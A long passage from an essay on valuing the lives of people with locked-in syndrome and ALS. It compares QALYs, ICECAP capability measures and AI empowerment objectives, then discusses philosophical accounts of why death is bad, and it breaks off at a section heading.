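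The simplest explanation is that people adapt and their lives really improve. They find new sources of satisfaction and stop dreading losses that have already happened. Aust and her co-authors suggest that this is why only one of their 15 patients had clinically relevant anxiety, compared with seven of the partners. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, a 2025 survey of people on ventilators after spinal cord injuries, also found that respondents tended to be optimistic, which its authors attribute partly to adaptation.

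Bruno and colleagues found that people who had been locked in for longer were happier, but unhappy people may have died sooner, which weakens this as evidence that people adapt. Rousseau and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same people over time. Of the 30 who rated their lives in both 2007 and 2013, 11 had improved, 10 had stayed the same and 9 had declined. However, the people in that study had already been locked in for a median of about seven years at the start, so it didn't cover the period when most adaptation would have happened. Physical recovery may also contribute to greater happiness over time. Sunnaas Rehabilitation Hospital's *How I live my Locked-in Life*, a study of Norway's whole locked-in population, links to results showing that most patients improve over time.

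People may also change the standard by which they judge their lives, which psychologists call response shift. Suppose someone once gave a week's skiing 8 out of 10 and now gives 8 to an afternoon with a grandchild. The person has adapted if the afternoon is as satisfying as the skiing was, but if they have only come to expect less, the two scores mean different things. Bruno and colleagues tried to limit this problem by tying the scale to each person's own memories. That does not fully solve it, because a person whose worst memory is the first month of being locked in may rate anything later quite highly. Memory can also lower the rating if the years before the illness seem happier in retrospect than they were.

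Part of the paradox may arise because outsiders who imagine being locked in think about the paralysis and forget the rest of the day. This fits the finding that healthy people give higher estimates when prompted to consider adaptation. *Understanding Quality of Life for People with Motor Neurone Disease*, a review of 23 papers, found that people on ventilators tended to rate their lives better than professionals or relatives had expected. But on the questionnaire about chosen areas of life, eight of the German partners underestimated the patient's rating and six overestimated it. Partners under greater strain gave lower estimates.

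A more troubling possibility is that people have adaptive preferences, meaning wishes they have reduced to fit what they can get. A person who gives up wanting to go out because nobody will take them may say they are satisfied, and a health service could use this as an excuse not to provide transport. One check is whether people still want what they lack. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with four people, who all used or wanted an eye-tracking computer. One also wanted a device for muscle training, which the local authority refused to fund, and another wanted much more physiotherapy. Three of the four reported a good quality of life, so they had reached it without ceasing to want more.

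Finally, surveys miss people who have died or do not answer. This matters most for ALS, because patients usually reach the locked-in state only if they accept a ventilator. *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* reports that more than 90% choose to die rather than have a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe. The choice depends heavily on where they live. According to *An Unimaginable Challenge*, between 27% and 45% of patients with ALS in Japan have ventilation through a tracheostomy, compared with 1% to 15% in the United States, and it is rare in the United Kingdom. Survey respondents may therefore be the patients who most wanted to live.

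The Polish study offers a small test of this, because 12 of its 17 patients with invasive ventilation had received it in an emergency, seven of them without any information beforehand. The emergency patients rated their lives no differently from those who had planned it. However, the study included only patients who had survived and agreed to take part. A stronger test would follow everyone from the first weeks, including those who later refuse treatment.

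Bruno and colleagues conclude that doctors should tell newly locked-in patients who wish to die that they have a good chance of becoming happy again, and should propose waiting until their well-being is stable, which may take a year. The surveys support giving patients this information, but doctors cannot use them to predict whether a particular patient will become happy again, and some people were still miserable years later.

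### Counting blinks in bits

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If a carer can ask a question and read the answering blink every ten seconds, the person can convey at most 360 bits an hour. If the carer misreads one blink in ten, each answer carries about 0.53 bits and the total falls to about 190.

A speech brain-computer interface records brain activity while a person tries to speak, and software turns the signals into words. Assume it produces 60 words a minute, roughly the speed early trials reached, from a vocabulary of 65,536 words. Picking one of those words takes 16 yes-or-no questions, so a word carries at most 16 bits.

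| | Blinking | Speech interface |
|---|---|---|
| Time to choose one word | 160 seconds | 1 second |
| Words in an hour | 22.5 | 3,600 |
| Most bits in an hour | 360 | 57,600 |

The interface carries 160 times as much information, or 80 times as much at half the speed. Both totals are upper limits, since they assume no mistakes or rest. The Polish interviews used blinking and eye-tracking and took three to four hours with breaks.

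How much these bits add to empowerment depends on how a designer describes the person's world. If the description includes every word the person produces, the interface raises their empowerment greatly. If it includes only the three decisions in the running case, about the visit, the evening class and the move, someone who can only blink can settle them with three blinks. That person has the same 3 bits a year as the patient on course B, as long as other people carry out the decisions. If nobody does, the person has 0 bits, even with the fastest interface.

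### Does more influence make life better?

The Polish and German patients gave almost identical ratings to the areas of life they cared about, although nearly all the Polish patients communicated by blinking and the Germans used their computers for a median of 11 hours a day. The comparison is rough because care also differs between the two countries and the researchers recruited patients differently in each. But it shows that people with very limited means of communication can report as much satisfaction as people with far more.

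Rousseau and colleagues compared people within one country. In 2013, those who used a yes-or-no code rated their lives at a median of 2, and those who did not rated theirs at 3. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took suicidal thoughts into account. Users of electronic devices rated their lives no higher than non-users (1.5 compared with 3, a gap that could be due to chance). People who have recovered some speech may need neither a code nor a device, which would make both look less helpful than they are. *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* argues that communication technology significantly improves quality of life, citing a 2007–2013 study in which 70% of patients did well. That appears to be the study by Rousseau and colleagues, which did not find this benefit.

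None of these studies measured the same people before and after they received a device. A rating that starts at 66 out of 100 also has little room to rise, however much a device helps. Speech seems to matter more than other movement. In the French survey, recovery of speech was still linked to happiness after adjustment for other factors. *Innovation, Adaptation, and Human Dignity in Assistive Robotics in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that quality of life in ALS is independent of physical function, except for speech.

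For many people, being able to communicate at all matters more than how fast they can do it. *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* (Bublitz, Becker and colleagues, 2026) cites a German survey of advance directives, the documents in which patients set out their wishes for future treatment. Patients with ALS named the loss of communication as a reason to stop life-prolonging treatment in 48% of these directives. But people do not always stop treatment at the point they expected to. One 44-year-old father had said he would reconsider treatment if his eye-tracking computer failed. When his eye movements were failing and he developed pneumonia, he used his remaining eye movements to ask for intensive care.

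Another patient, aged 56, blinked to confirm to his adult children that he wanted treatment to stop, one of the last times he managed to communicate. The blink carried at most one bit of information, the same as a blink to choose between two films. A single answer can matter just as much for relieving pain. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 participants reported pain, and most of those had not told clinical staff. A carer who regularly asked these patients whether they were in pain might help them more than a device that let them say thousands of other things.

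### How each measure values a locked-in life

Suppose two people each need the only available ventilator for a year. One communicates by blinking and the other through the speech interface, and both rate their lives at +3. An assistant that adds up the bits they can communicate would count the first person's year as 1/160 of the second person's, or a little over two days of it, and would give the ventilator to the person with the interface.

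Heitzig and Potham's objective gives extra protection to people with little power, but it would not reverse this choice. In a simple version, the person who blinks can reach two goals, the other person can reach eight, the exponents are 1 and a dead person has zero bits. Saving the person who blinks reduces the sum inside P by 1/2, and saving the other person reduces it by 7/8, so the assistant would still save the other person. The protection helps the person who blinks only if both will live and the assistant is deciding whose options to increase.

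If nobody else needs the ventilator, the assistant that adds up bits would keep the person who communicates by blinking alive for as long as possible. With 12 waking hours a day, each further year adds up to 1.6 million bits. A further year would add just as many for someone who communicated at the same speed but rated life at −4 and wished to die.

The QALY can err in the other direction. Svernling and colleagues gave the EQ-5D to the four people they interviewed in Sweden. Their answers gave values of −0.429, −0.166, −0.166 and 0.122, which match the old UK value set. The negative values mean that the public rated the states of three of the four as worse than death, but none of them described their situation that way. For these three, the QALY would count every extra year as a loss, whether or not they wanted it.

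The person with the highest value, 0.122, reported no pain, no anxiety and no problem with usual activities, and rated his own health at the top of the scale. He had regained some speech and could walk a few steps with support. If he had been unable to carry out his usual activities, as the other three were, his value would have been 0.094 lower, at 0.028. At that value, ten years of life without pain or anxiety come to 0.28 QALYs, or less than three and a half months in full health. The 2026 UK value set gives less weight to mobility and self-care, so it may give such a life a higher value, but it still depends on members of the public imagining what that life is like.

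## Do health measures based on capability answer the problem?

Both the EQ-5D and a count of bits can undervalue the lives of people with locked-in syndrome. Some health economists would instead ask what people are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed this idea, which also inspired Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power.

### What people can do and be

Sen separates functionings, the things a person does or is, from capability, which *The Capability Approach* describes as the combinations of functionings available to that person. Someone who stays at home by choice and someone who stays at home because the building has no lift have the same functioning, but only the first has the capability to go out. Asking people how satisfied they are could miss this difference if the second person has adapted to staying at home.

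Measures that ask about symptoms can also miss gains in independence. A wheelchair may make an older person far more independent without changing their health. Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*, note that it is hard to use a standard QALY analysis to compare the wheelchair with a treatment that slightly improves health.

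According to *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing*, Martha Nussbaum prefers a single list of capabilities for all contexts, while Sen thinks people should draw up lists for particular contexts.

A person's capability includes the lives they could lead but don't, which makes it hard to measure. Cookson (2005), in *QALYs and the capability approach*, judged that researchers could not yet estimate and value it directly. Asking people what they would pay was feasible but problematic, because preferences adapt to circumstances and people partly construct them when asked. Cookson suggested keeping the QALY and reinterpreting it as an index of the value of a person's capability. Courses A and B would still score 1.0 and 1.4. The ICECAP researchers changed the questions instead.

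### Five questions for adults

The adult version, ICECAP-A, has one question on each of five capabilities. Answers begin with phrases such as "I am able to" or "I can have" and range from level 1 (no capability) to level 4 (full capability).

To value the answers, interviewers showed 413 British adults descriptions of lives, each giving a level for all five capabilities. Participants picked the best and the worst feature of each life. Flynn and colleagues estimated values from how often people picked each level as best or worst, then scaled them so that a person giving the lowest answer to all five questions scores 0 and a person giving the highest answer to all five scores 1. The table applies their values to three invented sets of answers.

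| Being able to | Course A | Course B | A contented locked-in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| feel settled and secure (stability) | level 2: 0.101 | level 3: 0.192 | level 4: 0.222 |
| have love, friendship and support (attachment) | level 2: 0.096 | level 4: 0.228 | level 4: 0.228 |
| be independent (autonomy) | level 2: 0.084 | level 3: 0.156 | level 1: 0.006 |
| achieve and progress (achievement) | level 2: 0.091 | level 2: 0.091 | level 2: 0.091 |
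| have enjoyment and pleasure (enjoyment) | level 2: 0.069 | level 3: 0.154 | level 4: 0.181 |
| **Score** | **0.44** | **0.82** | **0.73** |

The locked-in person scores near the top of ICECAP-A, whereas the Swedish patients whom Svernling and colleagues interviewed scored near or below zero on the EQ-5D. Losing all independence lowers an ICECAP-A score by only about 18% of the scale, and love, security and enjoyment make up most of the rest. For people with severe disabilities who say they live well, ICECAP-A is a clear improvement on both earlier measures.

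### A zero that does not mean dead

On ICECAP-A, 0 means "no capability". Flynn and colleagues point out that a dead person has no capability, but a living person could have none too. They took this zero point from ICECAP-O, the version for older people. The designers of ICECAP-O chose it partly because they wanted to identify people in great need and were not trying to compare length of life with quality of life.

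Evaluators still have to count deaths somehow. Flynn and colleagues suggest treating a dead person as having no capability, which gives them a score of 0, and multiplying the scores of the living by time. The result is a number of years of full capability:

- Course A: 5 years × 0.44 = 2.2 years of full capability
- Course B: 2 years × 0.82 = 1.6 years of full capability

The longer course now ranks first, the reverse of the QALY result. Better answers for course B could not change this, because its two years can count for at most 2.0 years of full capability, and five years at the second-lowest level on every question count for more than that.

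The survey does not support that conclusion, because nobody in it gave up any years of life or compared a state with being dead. As *Happy with Your Capabilities?* observes, it is unclear where being dead would fall on the ICECAP scale. Suppose a patient thinks that being dead is as good as living in a state that scores d. Measured from that point, the value of any other state is:

value = (score − d) / (1 − d)

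If d is 0.3, course A has a value of 0.20 and course B 0.74. The totals become 1.0 and 1.5, almost the same as the QALY totals. Course B ranks first whenever d is above about 0.19, and if d is 0.5, the patient would rather be dead than on course A. The usual calculation sets d to 0 for everyone, so no state can be worse than death, and an extra year of life can never count as a loss, as with empowerment.

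Flynn and colleagues describe two ways to place death on the scale. Researchers can use time trade-off questions or, better, include length of life among the features that participants choose between. For this reason, teams working on social care and adolescent health have kept 0 as the value for being dead.

Some evaluators also count years of sufficient capability, a measure that gives no credit for capability above a threshold. *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes*, a 2026 trial with lonely and isolated people, set the threshold at level 3 on all five questions. One simple way to apply this is to treat level 4 as level 3 and divide the score by 0.85, the score of someone at level 3 on every question. Course A then gets 2.6 years and course B gets 1.8, which increases the longer course's lead. The threshold focuses the measure on people with little capability,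 but it also limits the credit for living well.

Researchers have not settled on a name for capability multiplied by time. *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* found the calculation in only five of 22 economic evaluations, under names that included "capability QALY", "years of well-being" and "capability adjusted life years".

### Seven questions for the end of life

ICECAP-A has no question about pain. The ICECAP Supportive Care Measure (ICECAP-SCM), for people near the end of life, has one question on physical suffering and another on emotional suffering. According to the University of Bristol's *ICECAP-SCM* page, the measure's developers interviewed older people living in the community, in residential care and under palliative care. *Assessing the capability to experience a 'good death'* explains that they kept the list of questions short because very ill people would have to complete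 it and because a long list is hard to weight.

*Values for the ICECAP-Supportive Care Measure (ICECAP-SCM)* (Huynh, Coast and colleagues, 2017) presents the two published sets of values for the UK, estimated from a survey of 6,020 people. *German tariffs for the ICECAP-Supportive Care Measure (ICECAP-SCM)* (Dams, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) reports the same exercise with 2,996 German adults. The table shows how much of the scale lies between the worst and best answers to each question, using the German values from choices of best and worst features.

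| Capability | Share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Dignity: keeping one's dignity and self-respect | 18% |
| Love and affection: being with people who care | 17% |
| Being supported: having help and support | 17% |
| Freedom from physical suffering | 14% |
| Choice: having a say in decisions about life and care | 14% |
| Preparation: making the preparations one wants to make | 12% |
| Freedom from emotional suffering | 8% |

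Preparation covers much of what the Australians interviewed by Peasgood and colleagues wanted from their last weeks. One version of the questionnaire mentions funeral plans and saying goodbye.

This measure includes experience because its developers put it on the list. If a drug takes away a dying patient's pain but doesn't enable them to do anything more than before, it raises their score but not their empowerment.

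The effect is limited, however. Consider a patient who is always in physical and emotional suffering but has the best answer to the other five questions. On the German values, this patient scores 0.77. Ten weeks in that state count as 7.7 weeks of full capability, so they are valued above seven weeks with no suffering and the best answers to the other questions. Because the score is a sum, suffering can never lower it by more than a fixed amount, even if it ruins everything else for the patient. One of the two UK value sets includes interactions between the questions, which could capture some of this. Dams and her co-authors tried to include interactions in the German values but did not get stable results. They also found that British respondents gave physical suffering more weight than Germans did.

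The German values are also odd in that "always" experiencing emotional suffering scores slightly higher than "often" experiencing it. Dams and colleagues suggest that the two phrases are less distinct in German and note that participants never compared them directly.

The suffering questions also fit Sen's definition loosely, because they cover how often a person suffers, not whether relief is available. A patient who turns down morphine to stay alert for a visitor loses points even though she could have had relief. Counting her suffering anyway may be an advantage in a measure of how someone's last weeks go.

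### Tests and early uses

The evidence that ICECAP-SCM works is encouraging but limited. *An analysis of the construct validity and responsiveness of the ICECAP-SCM* (Myring, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) compared it with other questionnaires among 68 patients of three UK hospices. Its scores correlated well (0.73) with those of the McGill questionnaire, which covers quality of life in life-threatening illness. Among the 36 patients followed for four weeks, scores on the two measures tended to change in the same direction.

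Results for individual questions were more mixed, and only 10 of 25 predicted associations appeared. Answers on emotional suffering were strongly related to those on anxiety or depression in the EQ-5D-5L (a correlation of −0.74, negative because the scales run in opposite directions). Answers on physical suffering were only weakly related to the EQ-5D-5L question on pain (−0.24) and more strongly to weakness or lack of energy (−0.51). Patients seem to have understood "physical suffering" as more than pain. The two studies that supplied the data also excluded some of the sickest people, and one excluded anyone who was actively dying.

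Other people find the questionnaire harder to answer on a patient's behalf. In *The ICECAP-SCM tells you more about what I'm going through* (2016), health professionals answering for patients made errors in 6.7% of cases, compared with 3.5% on the EQ-5D-5L. They found the EQ-5D-5L easier because it covers observable states of health. An AI assistant relying on observation alone would probably have the same trouble scoring a patient's dignity or preparation.

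Capability has so far been a secondary measure in economic evaluations. *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions* identified ten evaluations that used it, none as the main measure of health outcomes. QALYs and capability sometimes changed in opposite directions. For people with diabetic foot ulcers, the change in QALYs was negative and the change in capability was positive, while a study of older people in declining health found the reverse.

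*Preparing for responsive management versus preparing for renal dialysis* describes a trial close to the running case. It compares two groups of older people who have advanced kidney disease and several other illnesses. One group prepares for dialysis and the other for care that manages symptoms without it. The researchers planned to record survival, days out of hospital and ICECAP-SCM answers, and to calculate both the cost per QALY and the cost per year of full or sufficient capability. If dialysis lengthens life but makes it harder, the two calculations could favour different groups only because their measures set zero at different points.

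### Counting all goals alike

Like Sen's approach, goal-attainment power is concerned with what people could achieve, but it drops the list of what matters. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom requires a person's power to depend only on how attainable their possible goals are, regardless of which goals those are. They adopt it because lists of fundamental capabilities are difficult to compile, and an assistant working from one would need a deep understanding of what the items mean.

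Because the power measure is neutral between goals, the weight it gives to suffering depends on how many attainable goals are listed. Suppose a patient can reliably attain eight goals, and good care adds a ninth, a night without pain. Their power rises from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If the programmer had listed 1,000 goals that the patient could already attain, the same night would add about 0.001 bits. On the German ICECAP-SCM values, by contrast, moving from constant physical suffering to the best answer is worth 14% of the scale, however many other things the patient can do.

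A designer could give pain more weight in the measure by listing each goal twice, once as achieved in any condition and once as achieved without pain. Relieving pain would then double the number of attainable goals, which adds a full bit. But listing each goal with and without blue curtains would mean that the power to choose curtains also adds a full bit.

### Influence without attainment

Sen's focus on what people can achieve still has an advantage over counting influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a chain of three quantities:

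floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the amount of information, in bits, that an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens. If a patient is equally likely to want any of four things and events always make clear which one, goal revelation is 2 bits.

The first inequality holds because, if people usually get what they pursue, an observer who guesses the goal from the outcome will usually be right. The second holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Events therefore cannot contain more information about the goal than the actions transmit, and empowerment is the most information that any actions could transmit.

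The floor follows from the observer's chance of guessing wrong. With N equally likely goals, no two of which can come true together, and goal-attainment power I, that chance is at most e = 1 − 2^I / N. The floor is then:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. If e is so high that the observer could do as well by guessing at random, the floor is 0. If a person can attain each of two goals with 90% probability and the exponent ζ is 1, then e is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version of this example, actual goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

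The guarantee does not work in the other direction. In another of their examples, a person has four possible goals, three steps in which to act and a board of seven switches. A robot can connect either the switches or the goals to the person's controls:

| The robot connects | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
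| the four goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

With the switches connected, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each of the three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the goals connected, they can attain one of four goals at one of the three steps, or do nothing throughout, which makes only 13 histories. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore connects the switches and blocks every goal. A hospital room would have the same fault if the patient could adjust the lamp, blinds and bed in hundreds of ways but could not go home, see their daughter, sleep without pain or stop treatment.

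Myers and colleagues' guarantee about average reward does not rule this out, because they assume that goals are evenly spread, but none of this person's goals concerns the switches.

Goal revelation can also mislead. Suppose someone swaps the wires in the two-goal example, so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person never gets what they want, and the floor drops to 0.

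These are extreme cases, built to separate the three quantities. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no wires were swapped. The scores tended to rise and fall together, but empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state best in only 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in only 41.8%.

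High attainment thus guarantees some influence, but a person can have high influence and still be unable to attain anything they want. The guarantee covers only the goals on the list, so a patient in agony can score perfectly on attainment if nobody lists freedom from pain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself.

### Who writes the list?

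Proponents of empowerment can object that a list of capabilities brings back the value judgements they set out to avoid. Such a list could also leave out what a person wants, as the lists of goals in Du and colleagues' experiment sometimes did.

The weights are open to the same objection. Flynn and colleagues found two groups among their survey respondents. Attachment mattered most to 216 people, while 197 put stability first, with autonomy close behind. The published values average the two groups. An assistant that maximised ICECAP-A scores might keep arranging company for a patient who would rather be left alone.

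But leaving out the list does not remove the judgements, because someone still has to decide which differences count as distinguishable, and counting every goal equally is a choice of weights. Equal weights make a night without pain worth as much as a choice of curtains, which few patients would accept. Heitzig and Potham also need a set of possible goals, and suggest deriving it from what large language models have learned about people's goals in general. A published list of seven capabilities is at least short enough for patients and doctors to read and dispute. By contrast, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising goal attainment could exploit the choice of its own goal list, a problem they address in a companion paper.

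The objection is stronger against applying the public's weights to one patient than against having a list at all. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the assistant starts without knowing a person's goals and gives more weight to some as it learns about them. A patient could show their goals more directly by striking out items on the ICECAP-SCM list, adding others and saying which matter most. They would also have to say which states, if any, they consider worse than being dead, because none of the ICECAP value sets include this.

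## Is death bad for the good life it takes away or for the options it closes?

A patient who rates a state of health as worse than being dead assumes that death can be better for a person than staying alive. Most philosophers who write about death now agree, because they think death is bad for a person to the extent that it takes away a good life the person would otherwise have had. An empowerment objective implies instead that death is bad because it ends a person's choices, whatever those choices would have led to. An older tradition holds that death is not bad for the person at all.

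### Epicurus's argument

In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, the Greek philosopher Epicurus advised his reader to get used to the belief that "death is nothing to us". He argued that good and bad require awareness, which death removes. He also argued that death harms no one, because it has not come while we exist and we no longer exist once it has.

The letter leaves out some steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), an article that its author revised in July 2026, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

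1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad.
2. Death is not an experience, so it is not bad in itself.
3. Anything else is bad for a person only if it makes them have something that is bad in itself.
4. Being dead does not make anyone have experiences.
5. Death is therefore not bad for the person who dies.

The argument is about being dead. It is compatible with dying being bad, since a dying person may be in pain. Its third step is the weakest. A general anaesthetic may give a patient no pleasure, but it is good for them because it prevents the pain of the operation. If preventing pain can be good for someone, preventing pleasure can be bad for them, and an early death prevents a great deal of pleasure.

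Epicurus also assumed that a misfortune can happen only to someone who exists at the time. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, tests this assumption with the case of a man on a remote island whose life's work collapses at home on Friday. The news would reach him on Monday, but a shark kills him on Sunday. If the collapse is a misfortune for him, it can hardly matter whether it came just before his death or just after. McMahan concludes that the assumption holds for toothache and most other misfortunes but not for death.

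Even if Epicurus were right, medical decisions would change little. McMahan points out that continuing to live could still be good for a person, who would be alive to benefit from it, so a doctor would still have a reason to save them. It could also be bad for them, which would be a reason to let them die. Epicurus also did not recommend the longest possible life. He wrote that the wise choose the most pleasant time over the longest, just as people choose the more pleasant food over the larger portion.

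### The life a person would have had

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, gave the reply that most philosophers now accept, the deprivation account. Being dead is not an unpleasant condition, and Shakespeare has not suffered more of it than Proust, although he died three centuries earlier. Death is bad because of what it takes away. Rubio, in *Death’s Shadow Lightened*, describes a version by Fred Feldman that compares whole lives:

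badness of a death = value of the life the person would otherwise have had − value of the life they did have

According to a review of Bradley's *Well-Being and Death* (2009) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, nearly everyone in the debate accepts that death harms people by depriving them of goods, but they disagree about which goods. Bradley argues that pleasure is what gives a life its value, while Nagel also includes perception, activity and thought.

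The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have lived another 30 years. In one version, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. In the other, she would have suffered for 25 years and then prospered for five. Suppose a good year counts as 1, a bad year counts as −1, and Hilda's first 25 years were all good. In the first version, her longer life would have been worth 25 + 25 − 5 = 45, so the badness of her death is 45 − 25 = 20. In the second, it would have been worth 25 − 25 + 5 = 5, so the badness is 5 − 25 = −20, which means that dying at 25 was better for her than living on.

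The QALY calculation for the running case has the same structure and uses health-state values to measure the goods. This is why dying today could score higher than course A once the patient's pain became extreme.

### The options a person would have had

The option-loss account measures how bad death is by the number of choices in the lost years instead of the value of those years. It states what empowerment formulas, whose values cannot go below zero, imply about death, and is not an established position in philosophy. If Hilda would have had four distinguishable futures in each of the 30 years, she loses 2 bits a year, or 60 bit-years in total.

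| The 30 years Hilda loses | Badness on the deprivation account | Badness on the option-loss account |
|---|---|---|
| 25 good, 5 bad | 20 | 60 bit-years |
| 15 good, 15 bad | 0 | 60 bit-years |
| 25 bad, 5 good | −20 | 60 bit-years |

On the options account, the loss from death can never fall below zero, because each closed option counts the same, whether its outcome would have been good or bad. Both accounts treat a permanent coma as equivalent to death, because it contains neither experiences nor choices. Nagel observes that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma for twenty years and then dying without waking.

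An objection to the deprivation account gives option loss some support. Rubio, who defends a modern form of Epicurus's view, points out that people ordinarily miss out on good things, as when someone spends the afternoon at an art exhibition and misses a concert. Rubio then imagines two cases. In one, an epidemic kills everyone in a remote village, and nobody outside will miss them. In the other, a group of card players narrowly fail to win millions that would have transformed their lives. Even if the total value lost is the same, Rubio expects people to think the epidemic far worse.

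Option loss seems to explain why, since the card players still have choices and the villagers have none. But a large enough group of card players could lose as many bits in total as the villagers, so the explanation works only if losing one's last choice counts for more than losing one of many, as it does in Heitzig and Potham's objective. The explanation also implies, implausibly, that the epidemic would be just as bad if the villagers had years of agony ahead of them with the same number of choices.

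### Similar views in philosophy

In a later version of the essay, Nagel added that experience itself has positive value, so life can be worth living even when its bad experiences outweigh its good ones. Like an option count, this view assigns some value to being alive and conscious. The two differ for a person who can only watch and listen, who has experiences but no options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Nagel to mean that the value of experience outweighs any suffering, and objects that people would rather be unconscious during surgery than feel the knife. The objection defeats that strong claim, but Nagel's own wording is more cautious. Both versions of the essay allow that enough particular evils "can perhaps outweigh" the general goods of life.

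Nagel also calls death the cancellation of "indefinitely extensive possible goods", which sounds close to option loss but covers only good possibilities. He notes in passing that a person is fortunate when a bad possibility does not come about, whereas an option count treats that as a loss too.

One of Nagel's examples is harder for a deprivation account based on pleasure to explain. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant. A carer satisfies his remaining desires and he does not mind his condition, but most people would think something terrible had happened to him. He may have lost little pleasure, but he has lost most of his options. A deprivation account can explain the case as well as an options account can if it includes thought and activity among the goods of life, and unlike an options account, it does not have to count the escape from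 a painful future as a loss.

Bernard Williams tried to explain why death is bad by looking at what people want. Someone who wishes to die may still want food and clothes for as long as they live, but this gives them no reason to go on living. A father's desire to give his daughter a good start does not depend on his being alive, and it gives him a reason to stay alive so that he can help her. Williams called desires like the father's categorical. Pomona College's *Williams on immortality*, a set of lecture notes, explains that getting rid of a categorical desire does not satisfy it. A pill that stopped the father from caring about his daughter would not give him what he wanted.

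Williams holds that a premature death is bad because it thwarts these desires. One unfinished task may be reason enough to live, but options the person does not want add nothing to that reason, however many there are. McMahan agrees that thwarted desires make a death worse, especially if the person has made sacrifices for the future, but doubts that they are the whole explanation. A six-year-old who dies may lose a career and a marriage without ever having wanted either.

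According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm emphasises that people do not want their lives to be all over. A review in Berfrois discusses Kamm's Limbo Man, who would rather have a good year a century from now than the same year today. The reviewer sees no reason to want this. Counting options does not supply a reason either, because the year contains the same choices whenever it comes. Limbo Man wants to put off the end of his life, and that wish does not depend on how many options he has.

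In a footnote to the later version of his essay, Nagel suggests that the deprivation account misses something of this kind, because lost possibilities do not fully explain what is disturbing about the prospect of permanent nothingness. If so, people may fear death partly because of the ending itself, which a count of lost goods or lost options leaves out. Postponing death would still not always be worthwhile, since a person can dread the end and also find the time before it unbearable.

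### When is a dead person worse off?

George Pitcher suggested that death can harm people before they die. Someone whose death will leave a project unfinished may already be worse off, although they do not know it. This explains the harm of thwarted desires better than the harm of lost pleasures, which the person would have had only later.

Julian Lamont held that death harms a person when the loss becomes certain, which may be the moment of death. But people who catch an infection become worse off only when they fall ill. By analogy, death would harm a person during the years they would have enjoyed. Bradley defends this view, although most theorists reject it, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The view requires a dead person to have a level of well-being, presumably zero. According to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a corpse, like a bag of concrete,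 has no level of well-being, not even zero.

A better reply is that the deprivation account compares the value of two whole lives, so death can be a harm even if there is no particular time at which the dead person is worse off. Comparing whole lives also avoids the choice between counting the dead as zero and leaving them out, which changed the ranking of courses A and B under Heitzig and Potham's objective.

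### Which life should we compare it with?

Keats died in his twenties and Tolstoy at 82, and most people think only Keats's death was tragic. Nagel agrees that Keats lost more, but suspects that Tolstoy's death was a misfortune too, because we can always imagine a person living longer. McMahan replies that we can imagine wretched lives as easily as happy ones. He argues that the loss depends on the further life the person would in fact have had, which in Tolstoy's case would probably have been short.

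Without a limit on which missed goods count, people would suffer misfortunes constantly. In a case that Rubio takes from Kai Draper, an airline passenger who gets pretzels but no magic lamp misses more good things than many deaths take away. Draper therefore counts only goods that the person could reasonably expect. The option-loss account needs a similar limit, because a lamp that grants wishes would also give its owner countless options.

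It can still be unclear what would have happened if the person had not died. McMahan imagines Mort, who dies at 30 from a haemorrhage caused by cancer. Without the cancer he would have had a long life, but if doctors had prevented only the haemorrhage, he might have had a few more days of agony. To judge how bad the death was overall, McMahan imagines Mort's life without the whole chain of causes that led to his death, including the cancer, and concludes that the death is a tragedy because Mort lost a long life.

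The same rule works for a cavalry officer whom an enemy soldier shoots seconds before another would have shot him. Removing the chain of causes removes the battle, so the officer loses decades of life rather than seconds. The rule gives a different result for Joe, a 29-year-old man with an undetected disease that will kill him within two months. If a bus kills him first, removing the accident leaves the disease, so he loses at most two months of life to the accident. McMahan attributes Joe's larger misfortune, the loss of a normal future, to the accident and the disease together.

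If doctors can stop Mort's haemorrhage but cannot cure his cancer, McMahan says they should instead consider the life he would have once the bleeding stopped. His death can be a tragedy even if postponing it is against his interests. For the patient in the running case, good health would be far better than either A or B, but nobody can offer it, so the relevant comparison is between A and B.

### Weak links to a later self

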